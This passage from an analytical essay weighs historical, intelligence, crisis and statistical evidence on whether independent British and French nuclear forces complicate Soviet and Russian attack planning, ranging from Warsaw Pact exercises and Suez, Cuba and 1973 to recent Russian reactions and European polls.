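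France's first nuclear bombers entered service that same autumn, and Britain already had a bomber force. Soviet planners were evidently prepared to invade a country that had, or was about to have, its own bomb. But the plan assumes that NATO has already fired and sets out how to win, so it is a poor test of the complication effect, which is supposed to stop a war from starting.

A study from the same year by General Ivashutin, the head of Soviet military intelligence, gives a better idea of why the Soviets might not have cared who owned which missile. He argued that Soviet air defences could destroy incoming NATO missiles before they did unacceptable damage, and that the Soviet Union could win because the West was more vulnerable to nuclear devastation. Anyone who believed this had little reason to fear an extra missile from Britain or France. The Wilson Center points out that the documents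 give no evidence of an intention to launch a surprise attack, so they don't show that Soviet leaders considered an invasion and dismissed the allied forces.

### Seven days to the Rhine

A 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise, "Seven Days to the River Rhine", offers more promising evidence for advocates of second centres. The National Interest's *A Recipe for World War III* (2016) describes a scenario in which NATO first launched nuclear attacks on 25 targets in Poland, including Warsaw and Gdansk. The Soviet reply destroyed Bonn, Hamburg, Munich and several other West German cities, along with Brussels, Antwerp and Amsterdam. It also included two strikes on Denmark, but reportedly none on Britain or France.

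The magazine guesses that this was "probably" because both countries had nuclear arsenals not tied to the United States. The article says the Polish government released the Soviet documents after the Cold War, but it quotes nothing from them that explains why planners spared any country, so readers can only compare the possible explanations with the list of targets.

Fear of retaliation could explain why the reported targets include nothing in Britain or France. By 1979 each country had four missile submarines, and Soviet planners could have hoped that neither would launch its missiles unless its own territory was attacked. The same reasoning would explain why the reported targets include nothing in the United States.

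France had also left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and Moscow might have hoped that it would stay neutral. This doesn't explain the British case, since Britain's forces remained in the command. It would also weaken the case for the complication effect, because Soviet planners would have seen France as a separate decision-maker and been encouraged by the possibility that it would stay out of a war.

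The simplest explanation is that the exercise stopped at or near the Rhine. The magazine notes that the countries under attack were those the Pact would probably have occupied by the end of the week, and France would have come later if at all. The absence of strikes on Britain is harder to explain this way. The strikes on Hamburg, Antwerp and Amsterdam would have hindered reinforcements from Britain and North America, and a planner with that aim would normally want to hit British ports and airfields too.

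Fear is therefore the only one of these explanations that easily covers both countries, though geography might explain the French case and a general reluctance to widen the war might explain the British one. The exercise is weak evidence either way, because officers choose scenarios for training and may leave out whatever they don't want to practise.

Even if fear is the right explanation, it would support Gallois better than the Ottawa declaration. The British and French forces would have protected Britain and France, but the Soviet Union would still have destroyed the capitals and ports of their non-nuclear allies.

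### One alliance with one decision

American intelligence had a much larger sample. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), a top secret assessment now declassified, draws on Pact military writings and more than 100 exercises from 1970 to 1985 that featured nuclear use in Europe. NATO unambiguously fired first in about 55 per cent of the exercises and the Pact in 25 per cent. Both sides fired at once in 10 per cent, and CIA analysts could not tell who fired first in the remaining 10 per cent.

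Many of the cases in which the Pact fired first began when its commanders concluded that a NATO strike was imminent or unavoidable. The CIA thought the reasons given for NATO's first use matched real Soviet assessments, although blaming NATO was also useful propaganda. The opening of the 1979 exercise fits this pattern. That was the last year in which the analysts found the Pact practising for a massive NATO strike on the first day of a war, which the Pact had not seen in NATO's own exercises since 1962.

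These figures show which alliance the Pact expected to strike first. The CIA's finding about who would decide within NATO is evidence against the complication effect. Soviet officers and their allies did not distinguish American nuclear forces from British and French ones, and assumed that a single American-dominated NATO structure controlled them all. They expected NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American, to ask the alliance's council for permission to fire, and the US president to give the final authorisation.

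CIA analysts concluded that this came from Soviet officers projecting their own centralised command onto NATO, not from ignorance. Pact writers regularly described the technical features of British and French weapons correctly. But they treated the two countries' strategic missiles as longer-range versions of the American Pershing II, with the same types of target, and France's short-range Pluton as another replacement for an ageing American rocket. An Eastern European source had explained France's rejection of limited nuclear war in the mid-1960s, but the analysts did not find this discussed again in secret Pact writings.

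The Soviet response to Pershing II also suggests that Moscow gave little weight to France as a separate decision-maker. *STRATDELA Special #18*, an issue of a newsletter on strategic affairs, observes that the missile greatly alarmed Soviet leaders in the 1980s although its range fell slightly short of Moscow. French land-based missiles could already reach the city and caused no comparable alarm. The comparison is imperfect, because France had only 18 of these missiles and could not have hoped to disarm the Soviet Union with them. Still, planners who worried about a separate French decision should have been more concerned about these missiles.

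Warsaw Pact writers noticed that NATO allies differed over how soon to use nuclear weapons. They recorded West Germany's preference for using tactical nuclear weapons promptly, and the CIA thought they probably knew that Britain wanted to use them early to save its army in Germany. They expected the United States to be reluctant, because escalation could bring nuclear strikes on American territory. Since they also thought the president would have the last word, they hoped NATO would delay.

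British officials wanted a second decision centre in order to destroy this hope. As their doctrine supposed they might, Soviet officers doubted that Washington would fire early, but they did not go on to ask what London would do. The doctrine's logic may have been sound, but the Soviets do not seem to have followed it.

Pact planners saw some chance of breaking through NATO's first main defences without a nuclear response, but little if any chance that NATO would refuse to use nuclear weapons to hold the Rhine. In the terms of the model, the probability that the guarantor would use nuclear weapons was fairly low near the German border and close to 1 at the Rhine. A second decision centre could have made a large difference only in the area between them, where most of West Germany lies.

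British secrecy may have contributed to the failure. The Pact learned about NATO largely by watching its exercises. It watched so closely that the period of conventional fighting before nuclear use lengthened in both alliances' exercises at nearly the same pace. Britain took part in NATO's planning, and Freedman observed that its officials avoided discussing when they might act alone. A Soviet officer watching these exercises would have seen Britain following the common procedure. Hoell concludes that governments have to cultivate the effect through their forces, doctrine and signals, because owning the weapons is not enough to produce it.

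The Soviet view, which the CIA called a misperception, may have been more accurate about Britain than about France. Davis finds it inconceivable that Britain would use Trident if the United States objected. If that is right, it was reasonable for Soviet planners to expect Britain to follow the United States.

They were also creating a serious danger. Soviet doctrine called for a massive pre-emptive strike if Soviet forces detected that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons on a large scale, and the CIA judged that Soviet officers lacked confidence in their ability to detect this. A French warning shot could easily have looked like the start of NATO's attack. In a passage headed "An Unrecognized Wildcard", the CIA warned that if the Soviets failed to recognise a French strike as independent, their response could draw the rest of NATO into a nuclear exchange, and that a British strike might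 do the same. This assessment of the Soviet side is evidence that an independent force could trigger a wider nuclear war.

The assessment is limited because it relies on peacetime military writings. Soviet political leaders may have thought differently from their officers, though the CIA considered a major disagreement unlikely. The analysts also expected Moscow to reconsider its view as France bought longer-range missiles and better submarines, but the Cold War ended before anyone could see much of the result.

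Soviet diplomats, unlike Soviet officers, did single out Britain and France. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025) recounts that whether to count the two countries' arsenals has come up repeatedly since SALT I, the first round of American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev called for the elimination of British and French systems over five to ten years. The weapons clearly mattered to Moscow, but a negotiator could count British, French and American warheads together as one side of a balance without believing that the three governments would make separate decisions.

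### What Russian experts have written since 2010

The best recent evidence comes from RAND Europe's 2025 study, *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents*, which reviews what Russian military experts published between 2010 and 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for the study and might have preferred to hear that its submarines worried Moscow as an independent force, so the mixed findings are, if anything, more believable.

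The Russian experts still saw NATO as a tool of American policy and rarely discussed the British or French forces as part of its deterrence. They took Britain's weapons seriously, however. *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?* (Wolford, Black and van Hooft, 2025), an article on the study, quotes a Russian judgement that the British force "guarantees unacceptable damage to any aggressor". But many Russian writers doubted that Britain would decide for itself. Oleg Prikhodko of the Russian Academy of Sciences wrote in 2021 that dependence on American supplies "firmly binds Britain to American strategic interests" for many years.

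Wolford and colleagues reply that Russian analysts confuse industrial dependence with a lack of operational control. The distinction is sound, since the United States could stop servicing British missiles but could not recall a submarine already at sea. But Prikhodko's point is partly political. A prime minister who needs US help for decades has a strong reason not to defy an American president, even if nothing on board the submarine prevents it.

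Russian opinion is also divided on this. According to Hoell, the study found that some strategists dismissed the British force as operationally subordinate to the United States, while others had more recently concluded that they might have underestimated it.

The experts took nearly the opposite view of France. They considered its force politically and technically independent, and highly credible, but did not think it was directed at Russia. This was partly because they regarded French leaders as friendlier than British or American ones, and partly because French doctrine had always concentrated on France.

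The complication effect requires a government that is both free to fire without Washington and willing to fire at Russia over an attack on an ally. Russian writers tended to see Britain as willing but not free, and France as free but not willing. In the model, both views lower *c*, the chance that an ally retaliates after the United States has held back. A planner who accepted both could take every British and French warhead seriously and still expect neither country to act alone in defence of Poland.

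Wolford and colleagues also judge that Russian thinkers probably already considered the French force de facto protection for other countries, citing a writer who thought that France could interpret its vital interests "extremely broadly". This fits badly with the view that the force posed no threat to Russia. Different experts may have held different views, or they may have thought France could in theory protect its neighbours but had no present quarrel with Moscow.

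The study also makes the stronger claim that Russia did not include Britain and France in its nuclear planning to a significant degree. Published articles cannot establish this, because Russian target lists are secret and experts who write for journals may know little about them or may not be free to discuss them. The study is good evidence of how educated Russians think about the question, but only indirect evidence of what the General Staff has prepared for.

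### Russian reactions to the European plans

Russian officials began to pay more attention in 2025, when Britain and France announced closer nuclear coordination and President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss protecting other European countries. In July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia would take the cooperation into account in its political and military planning. That autumn Wolford and colleagues also cited an article in *Red Star*, the Russian defence ministry's newspaper, in which Alexandra Ermina argued that Macron was departing from de Gaulle's tradition of strategic ambiguity.

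Ryabkov came about as close as any Russian official has to granting what the advocates claim, since he promised that planners would take the two forces into account. But he referred to their "aggregate potential", which suggests that planners would add the arsenals together. A larger combined arsenal can threaten more damage and may be harder to destroy, but it does not give an attacker another government to predict.

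Macron set out a more ambitious policy in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base, which *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* dates to 2 March 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry responded, as *STRATDELA Special #18* quotes it, that Britain and France were moving openly to joint planning for nuclear use. It argued that British participation linked this planning to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which France has always refused to join, and it referred to the "supposed full autonomy" of the French force. The ministry was now describing France much as Russian experts had long described Britain.

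Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, agreed that nuclear deterrence was the cornerstone of global security but added a reminder about non-proliferation. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, called the trend "rather dangerous" and said that France would have to join any disarmament talks. Leonid Slutsky, who chairs the lower house's international affairs committee, spoke of a "club of suicidal nations".

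These statements are hard to interpret for the same reason as the commentary of the 1960s. Russia benefits in negotiations from portraying the Western arsenals as one, because it can then demand limits on all of them together. Slutsky's remark reads like an attempt to frighten European voters. Officials with such motives would say much the same whether or not Russian planners privately thought Paris might act alone.

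The reactions suggest a problem for the allies. Moscow will not take France's protection of its neighbours seriously until France shows that it would fight for them, and joint planning is an obvious way to show this. But joint planning also makes it easier for Russia to regard France as one more part of an American-led bloc.

### Holding the whole coalition responsible

An adversary can treat several governments as one, even if it knows that they decide separately, by announcing that it will hold all of them responsible for what any one of them does. Under the November 2024 version of Russia's *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, aggression by one member of a military coalition counts as aggression by the whole coalition.

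The rule concerns blame and does not specify who Russian planners think would make the decision. If anything, it implies that they think the members can act separately, since a rule about collective responsibility would be pointless if the members could only act together.

It could nevertheless weaken the complication effect. Suppose that Russia has attacked a NATO country, the United States has decided not to use nuclear weapons, and Britain is considering a strike. If the president believes that Russia would answer a British missile by attacking American cities, he has an urgent reason to stop the prime minister. In the earlier example of a doubted guarantor and two allies, this pressure would only have to reduce *c* from 0.19 to below about 0.11, without ruling out an allied strike altogether, for the attack to become worthwhile again.

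If Britain fired anyway, the rule would push the United States towards joining the war. An American president who expected to be attacked whatever he did would have much less reason to stay out, and might want to destroy Russian missiles before they were launched. Russia's rule would then tie American survival to a decision made in Europe, as de Gaulle had wanted.

Moscow might not carry out its threat to punish the whole coalition. If one British missile had landed and the United States was still holding back, an attack on American territory would provoke the retaliation that Russia had so far avoided, so Russian leaders would have a strong reason to spare the United States. Like an American promise to defend Hamburg, the threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could lead to the destruction of the country that made it. But as with Healey's 5 per cent, an American president may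 act on the threat without thinking it very likely that Russia would carry it out.

The rule makes each ally's mistakes more dangerous to the others. If Russia applied it every time, any wrongful launch by Britain or France would draw in the United States. At the accident rate assumed earlier, America's 50-year risk of entering a nuclear war by mistake would rise from 9.5 to 13.9 per cent. Countries without nuclear weapons would also be at greater risk. According to one Russian article listed in *STRATDELA Special #18*, states receiving French warheads could become priority targets. In the newsletter's own interpretation, France plans for now to disperse aircraft or other delivery systems on allied territory, without stationing warheads there, and to keep the decision to fire for itself. A government that accepted French aircraft could therefore share the blame for a launch it could not prevent.

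## Crises, statistical studies and simulations

Soviet officers wrote their plans and exercises in peacetime, when misjudging Britain or France had no consequences for them. In a crisis, leaders have to act on such judgements. Britain had its own nuclear weapons during the Suez and Cuban crises, and Israel very probably had some during the war of October 1973.

### Suez, 1956

In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States, Britain's guarantor, opposed the attack. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, asking what position Britain would be in if a stronger state attacked it with modern weapons such as rockets. Britain thus faced a Soviet threat while at odds with its guarantor, which is close to the situation that officials later gave as the reason for a second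 decision centre.

Britain already had the beginnings of a nuclear force. Its first nuclear bomber, the Valiant, had entered service in 1955, and one had dropped a live atomic bomb in a test in Australia less than four weeks before Bulganin wrote. Bulganin threatened Britain anyway. He sent a similar letter on the same day to France, which had no nuclear weapons, so Britain does not seem to have been treated more gently for having bombs.

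Eden agreed to a ceasefire the next day. Historians usually say he did so mainly because the pound was under heavy pressure and Washington was blocking the financial help Britain needed, though the timing made the letter look effective. The Soviet Union also had few if any rockets that could reach Britain. A week later General Alfred Gruenther, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, warned publicly that a Soviet rocket attack on Britain or France would bring the destruction of the Soviet Union. The United States was thus still extending deterrence to both allies after helping to stop their war.

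Suez counts against the idea that owning a nuclear bomb protects a country from nuclear threats. It is a poor test of whether a bomb prevents attacks, because Bulganin could send a threatening letter at almost no risk and without meaning to act on it. Britain also had only a tiny nuclear force and had not yet tested a hydrogen bomb.

### Cuba, 1962: who alerted the bombers

By October 1962 the British force was much larger. Scott estimates in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that about 120 bombers were available, and considers their threat to the Soviet Union comparable to the threat Soviet forces posed to the United States. Royal Air Force crews also operated 60 American Thor missiles in Britain. Twigge and Scott (2000) explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October* that a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government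 could veto a Thor launch, so only the bombers carrying British weapons made Britain a separate decision centre.

At 11 a.m. on Saturday 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, Macmillan summoned the head of the air force, Sir Thomas Pike, and said he wanted Bomber Command ready to act if necessary but not alerted. Pike telephoned its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, who at 1 p.m. ordered Alert Condition 3, a precautionary stage that left the bombers at their main bases. In normal times each squadron kept one bomber ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* dates this practice to February 1962. Cross now brought the whole bomber force to the same fifteen-minute readiness, along with 59 of the 60 Thor missiles.

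Historians have disagreed about whether Cross had permission. His senior staff officer wrote that Cross was in continuous contact with the Air Ministry and the American bomber command. Cross remembered that he could reach neither, and said of the Americans that "there was no one at the end of the phone". Sagan suspected that ministers did not fully know what the air force was doing. Twigge and Scott reject the claim that Cross exceeded his authority, because the records show that Pike had spoken to him first and the rules let him order Alert Condition 3 himself.

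That settles the legal question better than the practical one. The same afternoon, the bomber crews went to cockpit readiness, five minutes from take-off, and Scott says it is unclear what Macmillan knew about this. Cross also seems to have brought the Thors to full readiness without consulting the Americans, although their officers at the bases would have noticed. Sagan found no sign that senior people in Washington knew British nuclear forces were on higher alert. Nothing went wrong, but the episode fits the warning that each new decision centre adds another military organisation whose actions political leaders may not monitor closely.

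There is almost no evidence of how Moscow reacted. Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove similar missiles from Turkey but never mentioned the Thors to London or Washington. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors to help Khrushchev save face, but Kennedy showed no interest. A Soviet intelligence officer in London later claimed that he had toured the air bases, seen pilots drinking beer and reported nothing alarming. Scott concludes that no evidence from 1962 can settle whether a second centre gave Moscow another reason for caution.

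Britain's nuclear force gave it only limited influence in Washington during the crisis, although Duff and Mason later listed influence as one of the force's purposes. Kennedy spoke to Macmillan by telephone and promised to tell him before doing anything drastic. Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted", and feared that a late British request for delay would look like cowardice.

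### What Castro and McNamara said later

In 1992 Fidel Castro said that if he had controlled the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, he would have used them, even if it meant Cuba's annihilation. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, he had sent Khrushchev a message that Moscow took as a call for a nuclear first strike on the United States. Khrushchev considered letting his commanders in Cuba decide whether to use the tactical weapons, but kept the decision in Moscow.

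An independent Cuban force would have been a second centre in the Soviet camp, and by Castro's account it would have fired if the Americans had invaded. This is a problem for supporters of de Gaulle's trigger, because it would have drawn the Soviet Union into a war that Khrushchev was trying hard to avoid. Schelling's argument implies that the same threat might also have deterred the invasion if Washington had known about it, but American intelligence did not know that the tactical weapons were there. Castro's claim is also weak evidence, since he made it thirty years later and never had to act on it.

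In 1983 McNamara wrote that he had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to start using nuclear weapons under any circumstances. NATO's strategy in the 1960s relied on the threat to use them first if a conventional defence failed. If his memory was accurate, McNamara told the allies in 1962 that their own nuclear forces were unnecessary but privately urged the president not to carry out the American threat. In the model, this would mean that the guarantor was less likely to fire first than the allies thought, which makes an independent European decision more valuable. However, McNamara was arguing publicly against first use by 1983 and may have remembered his earlier advice as firmer than it was.

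### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel had no formal alliance with the United States but depended on American arms, so its conduct is relevant to whether a small nuclear power can draw a large one into a conflict.

By the second day Syrian forces held more than half of the Golan Heights, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for Israel's survival. At the end of a meeting he asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to let the head of the Atomic Energy Commission prepare for a possible nuclear demonstration. Two ministers objected and Meir refused. This account comes from the Wilson Center's *Interview with Arnan "Sini" Azaryahu*. Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, was waiting outside and heard the story from Galili. Galili's own notes, quoted in Ynetnews' *'If that doesn't help, resort to extreme measures'*, describe much the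 same exchange, so this part of the story is fairly reliable.

Whether Israel readied any weapons is less certain. *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), based on almost a year of work in American archives and interviews, concludes that Israel probably did prepare some nuclear forces, most likely its Jericho missiles, as a precaution rather than a signal. The main witness is William Quandt, then the White House's senior Middle East official, who remembers an intelligence report that the Jerichos had gone on alert. Colby, Cohen and colleagues could not find the report, and James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, could not remember it. They think Dayan may have given the order without Meir's approval. The Israeli researcher Adam Raz disagrees on nearly every point. His *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* denies that Israel manipulated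 its arsenal in any way, and considers it very unlikely that anyone could have done so without authorisation from the highest level.

Writers disagree about whether Israel used its nuclear weapons to extort an airlift of arms from Washington. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1991 that it did, by arming its missiles on 8 October and telling the Americans. Colby and colleagues found no trace of such a threat in the records of American deliberations, and both Kissinger and the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, denied it. Colby and colleagues attribute the airlift to Soviet deliveries to the Arab side, Egypt's rejection of a ceasefire and domestic pressure on Nixon. They also note that the decision to resupply Israel came on 11 October, several days after the alleged threat.

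Ynetnews bases its case on a later message. On 12 October Meir's government sent Dinitz an urgent cable to use with Kissinger only if all else failed. Dinitz met Kissinger late that night, asked to speak to him alone and left at 12.23 a.m. By 1.15 a.m. Kissinger was telling him that the obstacles to the airlift had disappeared. The cable is missing from the Israeli archives. In 1979 Yigal Allon, one of the ministers who had opposed Dayan, remembered only that it was "very serious".

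The timing is suggestive, and a search for evidence of a threat on 8 or 9 October does not rule one out on the 12th. But Nixon had already promised to replace Israel's losses, and the Soviet airlift gave Kissinger a reason to hurry. Hersh's version is probably wrong. It is still unclear whether the later cable contained a nuclear threat, because nobody has found the text.

Quandt's explanation makes the question less important. In 1991 he wrote that American officials knew without being told that a desperate Israel might turn to nuclear weapons, and that this alone created "a kind of blackmail potential". They had long justified conventional arms for Israel partly on these grounds. This resembles what Beaufre expected, since the weaker partner's bomb gave the stronger one another reason to prevent its ally's defeat. It also suggests that a small arsenal can lead a guarantor to do more, at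 least in supplying arms.

A week later Israel does seem to have tried a deliberate signal. American analysts had warned it that Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt might carry nuclear warheads. According to Yuval Ne'eman, an adviser to the Israeli military, the chief of staff then ordered Jericho missiles moved into the open so that Soviet satellites would see them. Ynetnews adds that the Soviets thought Israel was preparing to attack and ordered a brigade near Kyiv to aim twelve missiles at targets in Israel. The brigade's commander later said that the orders specified conventional warheads, a detail American eavesdroppers did not pick up. If this is accurate, a small power's warning brought a superpower closer to attacking it, when it was meant to do the opposite. The story depends on one participant's memory and on second-hand reports, so it is weak evidence.

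Israel's nuclear weapons did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973, although both believed it had them. The two countries fought mainly over land that Israel had taken in 1967. Colby and colleagues think the weapons had some influence on these limited aims, though less than Israel's conventional strength and American support. Some writers have suggested that an Israeli nuclear hint halted the Syrian advance on 7 October, but heavy casualties and fuel shortages also explain the halt. Quandt (2023) observes that the war had more key actors than the Cuban crisis, which makes it harder to attribute the outcome to any single signal. This fits Gallois's theory in that a small arsenal may protect a country's existence without protecting territory it could survive losing.

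### What happens when more countries have the bomb

Statistical studies can average out the peculiarities of single crises by comparing many of them. An early contribution, *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (Bueno de Mesquita and Riker, 1982), assumes that a conflict between a nuclear and a non-nuclear country may turn nuclear, but that one between two nuclear countries is unlikely to, because each fears retaliation.

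The result follows from counting pairs. If *m* out of *N* countries have nuclear weapons, the number of pairs in which only one side has them is

m(N − m)

With ten countries, there are 9 pairs in which only one side has the bomb when one country has it, 16 when two do and 25 when five do. The number then falls, reaching zero when all ten have it. If nuclear war can happen only in these pairs, and every pair is equally likely to quarrel, the spread of nuclear weapons first raises the risk of nuclear war and then lowers it to zero.

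Their assumptions favour second centres in Europe. The Soviet Union was in two of these dangerous pairs when Britain and France had no nuclear weapons, and in none once both had the bomb. But this result depends on the assumption that nuclear countries almost never use their weapons against each other. Counting separate pairs also leaves out the dangers that worried McNamara and Kahn, which were accidents, pre-emption and wars that spread from one pair to another. The title of Bruce Berkowitz's 1985 reply in the same journal, "Proliferation and the Likelihood of War", refers to a different quantity. A change that makes a given war less likely to turn nuclear does not necessarily make war itself less likely.

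Later researchers tested the assumption that nuclear countries hardly ever fight each other. One earlier study had estimated that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than two states without nuclear weapons. An estimate that large usually means that one of the groups contains no wars, or almost none, so the model has too little data to estimate the effect. In "Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict" (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used methods better suited to rare events and found no significant difference. They also found that pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because countries expand their interests after getting the bomb.

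Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and most pairs of states never fight, so even a large reduction in risk would be hard to detect. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. It removes a reason for confidence in the pair-counting model without showing that the model is wrong.

### Counting defenders

In "Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior" (2007), Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley used a large database of international crises to compare the level of violence with the number of nuclear-armed participants. Crises with nuclear participants were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of war kept falling as the number of nuclear participants rose.

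This result is weaker support for the complication effect than it appears, because the count of nuclear participants ignores which side each country was on. A crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union has two nuclear participants, and so does one in which the United States and Britain together face a country without nuclear weapons. In the Suez crisis, which involved three nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union were both pressing Britain to stop a war that it had started. In crises with many nuclear participants, the superpowers also tended to be directly involved and to have other reasons for restraint.

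Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser studied protection more directly in "Signaling Alliance Commitments" (2014), using data from 1950 to 2000. Countries formally allied with a nuclear power were less likely to become targets of attack, but stationing the protector's nuclear weapons on the ally's territory added no detectable benefit. An alliance with one nuclear power already seems to deter, which supports the credibility of the guarantor's promises and somewhat weakens the case for second centres. However, the result is an average over many opponents, most of them much weaker than the Soviet Union, and the case for second centres depends on the opponent that might doubt the promise.

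Nobody appears to have published a statistical study of whether an ally is safer with several nuclear-armed defenders than with one. NATO members provide little basis for comparison, because each has had at least two nuclear-armed allies, or one besides its own force, since Britain's first test in 1952. Japan and South Korea have relied on the United States alone. But they also differ from West Germany or Norway in their opponents, geography and American deployments, so a researcher comparing them could not tell which factor explained any difference in safety.

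Two studies bear on the theory indirectly. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reports that several measures of nuclear stability are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. Beaufre wanted to restore some nuclear instability because he feared such conflict. Sanaei created an index of the risk that a country's nuclear weapons would be used without its leaders' authorisation, and found that riskier arsenals deterred more in disputes where national survival was not at stake. Leaders with riskier arsenals were also more cautious when deterrence failed. These findings are a poor reason to want unsafe weapons. Both studies' results are consistent with Schelling's claim that danger can deter, but neither study measured whether an additional ally's arsenal creates that kind of danger.

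### Why the numbers settle so little

The superpowers have never fought a war with each other, so, as Fogarty points out, nobody can test the theory of deterrence directly. The long peace might be due to nuclear weapons, but it might equally be due to alliances or the conventional balance.

A peaceful record is weak evidence about the effect of second centres. Suppose that a major attack on NATO in Europe would occur on average once in 50 years with the American guarantee alone, and once in 100 years with British and French forces as well. The chance of 70 years without an attack is then about 25 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now be about 67 per cent confident that the British and French forces helped. But if the American guarantee alone had already reduced the rate to once in 1,000 years, the chance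 of 70 peaceful years would be 93 per cent. Of the three cases, the peaceful record is therefore most likely under an American guarantee so strong that the British and French forces were hardly needed.

Small samples also make results unstable. Paul Huth's influential 1988 study of threats to defend an ally had only 58 cases from about a century. Signorino and Tarar (2006) turned the same logic into a formal model in which the attacker and the defender each anticipate the other's choice. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances and trade influenced both sides' decisions, and many of their findings contradicted Huth's. Increasing some factors could make deterrence more likely to succeed up to a point and less likely beyond it.

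Comparisons are also difficult because countries do not get nuclear weapons at random. Britain and France armed partly because they felt threatened, and anyone who simply compared armed and unarmed countries would mistake the danger that led to the bomb for an effect of it. Suppose that threatened countries have a 20 per cent chance of a serious crisis in some period and safe countries 5 per cent, and that nuclear weapons halve the risk. If only the threatened countries arm, 10 per cent of the armed countries will have a crisis and 5 per cent of the unarmed ones, so nuclear weapons will seem to double the risk even though they halved it. Researchers can adjust for rivalries and military strength, but they rarely have data on a government's private fears.

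### Brody's simulated blocs

Real cases are scarce, so Richard Brody, a political scientist at Stanford, created artificial ones. *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game developed at Northwestern University in which people run fictional countries. Players divide resources between consumers and the military, negotiate, form alliances and can go to war, while formulas determine whether they stay in office.

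Brody ran the game 17 times with American high-school students. Each run had seven countries in two opposing blocs, and at first only the leader of each bloc had nuclear weapons. Partway through, the other countries gained them too. Brody could compare the same players' messages and perceptions before and after the change.

The two tight blocs broke up. Players felt less threatened by the opposing bloc and more threatened by members of their own, and the smaller countries became less dependent on their leader. This is mixed evidence on second centres. Less fear of the other bloc might mean that the new weapons reassured their owners, as the hedging effect predicts, but more fear within the bloc matches the worry about triggers and about allies acting independently.

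NATO's history partly supports Brody's simulation. France left the integrated command six years after its first nuclear test and followed an increasingly separate policy, but Britain tied its force to the alliance and became more dependent on the United States for missiles. Brody's result may therefore describe what happens when allies acquire nuclear weapons without an arrangement like the Nassau agreement.

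The experiment is more useful for suggesting that second centres may change relations among allies than for estimating how much. The players were teenagers in a classroom, with no cities to lose and no staffs, voters or decades of shared history. All the smaller countries got the bomb at about the same time, so the experiment simulated general proliferation, not one or two allies joining an established guarantor. The sample is also small. Players in the same run reacted to one another, so their answers were not independent, and there were only 17 runs.

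### Polls and experiments since 2025

Doubts about America's promises have led to many surveys in Europe, though most measure views on policy rather than credibility. In April 2025, YouGov polled more than 9,400 people in France, Britain, Spain, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Sweden. According to Euronews' *Where do Western Europeans stand on nuclear weapons* (2025), respondents remained reluctant to develop national nuclear forces, and more than half of Swedes opposed having one.

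German support for talks with France on nuclear deterrence rose from 54 per cent in March 2025 to 75 per cent in December, according to Forsa polls for the German Council on Foreign Relations reported in IP Quarterly. Supporting talks does not mean believing that a French president would risk Paris for Berlin. An Elabe poll bears more directly on French willingness. It found that 59 per cent supported using the French arsenal to protect European allies, according to Militarnyi's *Nearly 60% of French Support the Use of France’s Nuclear Weapons*. This may make a French promise a little more believable, but respondents were not facing retaliation, and the president would decide alone.

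Survey experiments can do more, because researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, a chapter published in December 2025, presents such an experiment with the British public. Its title contradicts the usual explanation for second centres, that allies want their own weapons because they doubt the guarantor. In an earlier experiment in South Korea, Sukin found that making American nuclear protection seem *more* credible increased support for a national bomb, and attributed this to people's fear that Washington might use nuclear weapons when they did not want it to. An ally can therefore want its own decision centre because it doubts its guarantor's protection or because it fears unwanted nuclear use, a fear similar to what some Europeans felt about the American alert of 1973.

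The respondents in all of these surveys were people whom the weapons are supposed to protect. As Healey's remark implies, their answers reveal little about what would deter Moscow. Wolford and colleagues similarly complain that the wider European debate concentrates on arsenals and on reassuring allies and pays little attention to the adversary. A more useful experiment would put military officers or officials in the attacker's place, give some of them one nuclear-armed opponent and others three, and hold the total number of warheads constant. If the second group attacked less often, the number of governments would be the likely reason. No wargame or survey experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this design.

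## The cost and ageing of small nuclear forces

McNamara charged that small national nuclear forces were expensive and prone to obsolescence. These claims are easier to check than the forces' effect on an attacker, because Britain and France have been paying for and replacing theirs for more than sixty years.

A nuclear force is obsolete when it can no longer do the job its owner built it for, and prone to obsolescence if this keeps happening sooner than the owner planned. Whether it is expensive depends on its share of the defence budget and what else the money could have bought.

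### Bombers and two cancelled missiles

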